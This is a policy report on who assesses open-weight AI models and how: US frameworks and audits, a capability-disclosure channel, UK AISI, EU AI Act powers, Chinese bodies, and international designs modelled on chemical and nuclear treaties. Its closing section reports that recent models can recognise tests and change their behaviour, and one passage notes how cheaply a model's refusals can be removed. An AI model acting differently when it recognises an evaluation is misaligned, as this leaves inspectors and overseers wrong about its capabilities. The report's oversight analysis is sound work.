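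On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its framework for testing AI models. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it covered those models. Developers can hardly prepare for a review without knowing whether it applies to them.

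The question then passed to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, so its deadline would fall around February 2027. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, reports that the task force asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". A study of model control and accountability would almost certainly have to cover open-weight models.

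Six companies are setting up their own audits under a White House accord signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers: controls on the model, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Meta and NVIDIA, which both publish open-weight models, are among the six, but no Chinese developer signed the accord. Each company will choose its own auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat, and the accord has no enforcement mechanism.

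The two House committees published their warning about Chinese models on 20 November. Less than two weeks later, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The two positions are compatible if the government assesses the models without banning them.

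State auditing measures, such as California's AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315, affect released models only indirectly. A state can regulate auditors and developers that do business there, but it can't easily make a developer in Beijing hire an auditor, and a hobbyist who alters a downloaded model has no auditor to regulate.

### A channel for warnings

A review before release can't catch abilities that people discover or add later. A 2024 proposal would give the US government a way to learn of them. It adapts a practice from software security, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing.

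The channel has three roles. A finder, who might work for a developer, an evaluator or a university, reports evidence of a dangerous capability. A government coordinator decides whether the report is important and, if so, passes it to the defenders, the agencies responsible for that kind of danger. The defenders investigate further and respond, ideally before the news becomes public. If the capability were a new way to attack power stations, for example, the energy and cybersecurity agencies could warn the operators and use the same model to look for weaknesses. Congress would appoint the coordinator and strengthen developers' duty to report, while the president or Congress would choose the agencies to lead each group of defenders.

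Open-weight models differ from software in that no one can repair every downloaded copy. A warning about a model therefore has to go to the people who run the likely targets, and it has to reach them quickly, because any other user may discover the same ability and publish it.

Such a channel would work well for combined capability because it doesn't depend on a single developer noticing the danger. In one of the proposal's worked examples, improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it noticeably better at designing pathogens, and the reports let governments follow its progress and develop countermeasures in stages.

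Deciding what to report would be hard. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal said that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Under a vague rule, companies might overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything for fear of liability, or report too little for fear that the law wouldn't protect them. The channel also lost part of its legal basis when President Trump revoked the reporting duties in the Biden order. Foreign researchers might also hesitate to report to a coordinator in the White House.

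### UK AISI and other people's models

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit to dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. This gives the institute's testers a clearer job, but someone who wants to know whether an open-weight model treats job applicants fairly needs another assessor.

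UK AISI has more money than any other government agency that regularly tests leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It has published tests of the main Chinese open-weight models as well as American hosted ones. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which gives it access to threat information, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

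UK AISI has no regulatory powers, however. In July 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, expected a British AI bill that year, but the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill on the most advanced models. The institute sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. That arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the institute, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic did not let the institute examine Mythos 5.1. The US government reversed the policy by 12 October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He said afterwards that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

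The criticism that UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill applies less to open-weight models, since neither the White House nor Z.ai could have stopped it from downloading GLM-5.3. But the institute also needs closed models for two of its most useful results: its early warning of what open-weight models may soon do, and its measurement of how far they lag behind closed ones. With ordinary customer access, the companies' filters would have blocked some of the hacking tests, so the American models would have scored lower and the open-weight ones would have seemed closer behind than they were.

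### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union can compel AI developers to cooperate with an assessment, while Britain and the United States have to ask. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, it can require access to the model, including its source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

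The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption ends when a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk:

| Duty | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
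| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | No | Yes |

A model counts as open source only if its licence lets anyone use, alter and share it freely. Some open-weight models may not qualify. For instance, a strict regulator could treat the security review in GLM-5.3's licence as a restriction.

The Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, and a good model can stay below that line. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

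6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

That is a third of the threshold, though the model competed with the best of its time. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but someone first has to notice that the model warrants it.

The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel has to give its reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to investigate. This power is well suited to open-weight models, since a panel member can test published weights without asking the developer or waiting for officials to take an interest. It also lets scientists put on record a warning that politicians would prefer not to hear.

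The Act is weaker on what people do to a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Özcan and colleagues note that the Union's voluntary code of practice recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and instead encourages safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to later users. The AI Office could test an altered copy on its own initiative, but the Act doesn't oblige anyone to estimate what altered and combined models can do.

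Enforcement has geographical limits too. A Chinese developer with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore a fine, and an order to recall a model would not stop already downloaded copies from working. Even so, European companies would hesitate to build a product on a model that the Commission had rejected.

### Who assesses models in China

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese assessors are well placed to talk to their developers. Outsiders often know little about the assessors' work. Rost left China out of his comparison because he couldn't read the regulations in Chinese.

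The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the most power. A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register the service. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not detailed test results. Özcan and colleagues observe that the rules cover both open and closed models, but focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights more than on the unexpected abilities of advanced models. A foreign reader can therefore learn very little from a model's registration about whether it can attack a network.

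Two research bodies do work closer to UK AISI's. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, develops safety benchmarks and publishes some of the findings. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a risk management framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. A companion report describes tests of leading Chinese and foreign models for dangers including hacking, biological and chemical hazards, and deception. According to the report, none had crossed the laboratory's "red lines", though some were in the zone that called for stronger safeguards. The laboratory also develops and releases its own models, so it has a developer's conflict of interest.

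Chinese institutions founded the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. It is a network of existing organisations, including research bodies, rather than a single testing laboratory.

American readers have as much reason to doubt a Chinese institute's reassurance about GLM-5.3 as Chinese readers have to doubt CAISI's alarm. With a hosted model, such a dispute could be hard to settle because the institutes might be unable to confirm that they had tested the same model. With an open-weight model, they could compare hashes to confirm that they had the same file, agree on a test and publish their results on the same day. This may not remain possible, because the House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

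### Four designs for an international assessor

An international body could make such comparisons routine. Proposals and precedents suggest four designs:

| Design | Who would believe it | How fast it could act | Access it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing by national institutes | The members and their allies | Days to weeks | Released weights, plus consent for closed models |
| A scientific panel that reviews evidence | Most governments | Usually once a year | Published research |
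| An advisory board attached to a treaty body | The treaty's members and specialists in the field | Months | The model and secret knowledge about weapons |
| An inspectorate | Rivals who had accepted inspections | Years to set up, then days or weeks | Data centres, records and unreleased models |

Governments already test models jointly. Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In its first exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, members tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released with open weights. Because everyone could run the same model, differences in the results had to come from the testing or from chance. The exercise covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, so it was good practice for comparing methods but didn't show whether the model was dangerous. UK AISI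 and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 shows that two members can also assess a serious risk quickly.

China isn't a member of the network, so its developers could dismiss an unwelcome result as the work of rivals. Adding a Chinese institute would make joint findings far more persuasive, but members might then share fewer of their private tests. Britain hopes to bring the sides closer. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" and plans to use its G20 presidency to draw up a single set of global standards for advanced AI. That role is harder because Britain depends on Washington for access to American models, and President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

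Scientific panels have wider support because governments from every region help to choose their members. The UN General Assembly created one in 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the research once a year without telling governments what to do. The United States voted against the appointment of its members. The older International AI Safety Report, which the British government coordinated, drew on experts from 30 countries for its first edition in January 2025. It warned that future open-weight models would probably help even moderately skilled people with cyber attacks or biological experiments, as Özcan and colleagues recall in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

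A panel of this kind doesn't need access to models, so no company or government can block its work by withholding them. But it can't review results that governments keep secret, and it would be too slow to warn anyone about a particular release. GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 by about two months, and both could appear and spread between two annual reports. The panel would be better at settling arguments about method, such as why DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed two months behind on one set of tests and eight months behind on another.

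### Borrowing from chemical and nuclear treaties

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty banning those weapons, has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts from different countries. The board regularly considers how new technology affects the treaty and advises the organisation's director-general. Özcan and two colleagues suggest that bodies like this work with AI institutes and exchange intelligence with them. Chemists would explain which steps in making a nerve agent are hardest, and AI testers would check whether a model helps with them.

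This would fill the gap that makes danger so hard to judge, since few people know both weapons chemistry and how to get the most out of an AI model. The board could have an open-weight model tested without the developer's help. It would have to keep the details secret and publish only a conclusion, but 25 experts from countries that distrust one another would be harder to suspect of bias than any one government. The board normally only advises, and a thorough study by one of its working groups can take a year or two, so an urgent question about a new model would need a quicker procedure.

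The design depends on having a suitable treaty body to attach the board to. A mistake could do the most harm in biology, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no such body, only a support unit with a handful of staff, and there is no comparable treaty on hacking.

An inspectorate would be the most far-reaching option. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares what it has, and the inspectors measure, count and seal it, and install cameras. They can do this because a bomb needs a physical quantity of material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters.

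Unlike plutonium, model weights can be copied without reducing the original, and even the largest fit on a disk that fits in a pocket. Once a developer has published a model, inspectors could not keep track of the copies. They could only do useful work before then, by visiting the data centres where companies train models, checking declared training runs against the chips (which would require a registry) and testing the models. For this they would need more access than any AI company now gives a foreign government.

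Rival states might believe such inspectors, because each would have agreed to the procedure and could send its own nationals to take part. But in the 1980s Iraq accepted IAEA inspections of its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme at others. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme, the IAEA's members took until 1997 to agree on stronger inspection rules, and adopting them was optional. A six-year delay would be long for AI, where UK AISI measures the lag between closed and open-weight models in months.

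AI inspectors would also face a problem that nuclear inspectors don't. Rost notes that recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, and that full access to the weights doesn't solve this. An inspectorate could confirm which model a company had trained and on how many chips, and still be wrong about what the model could do.
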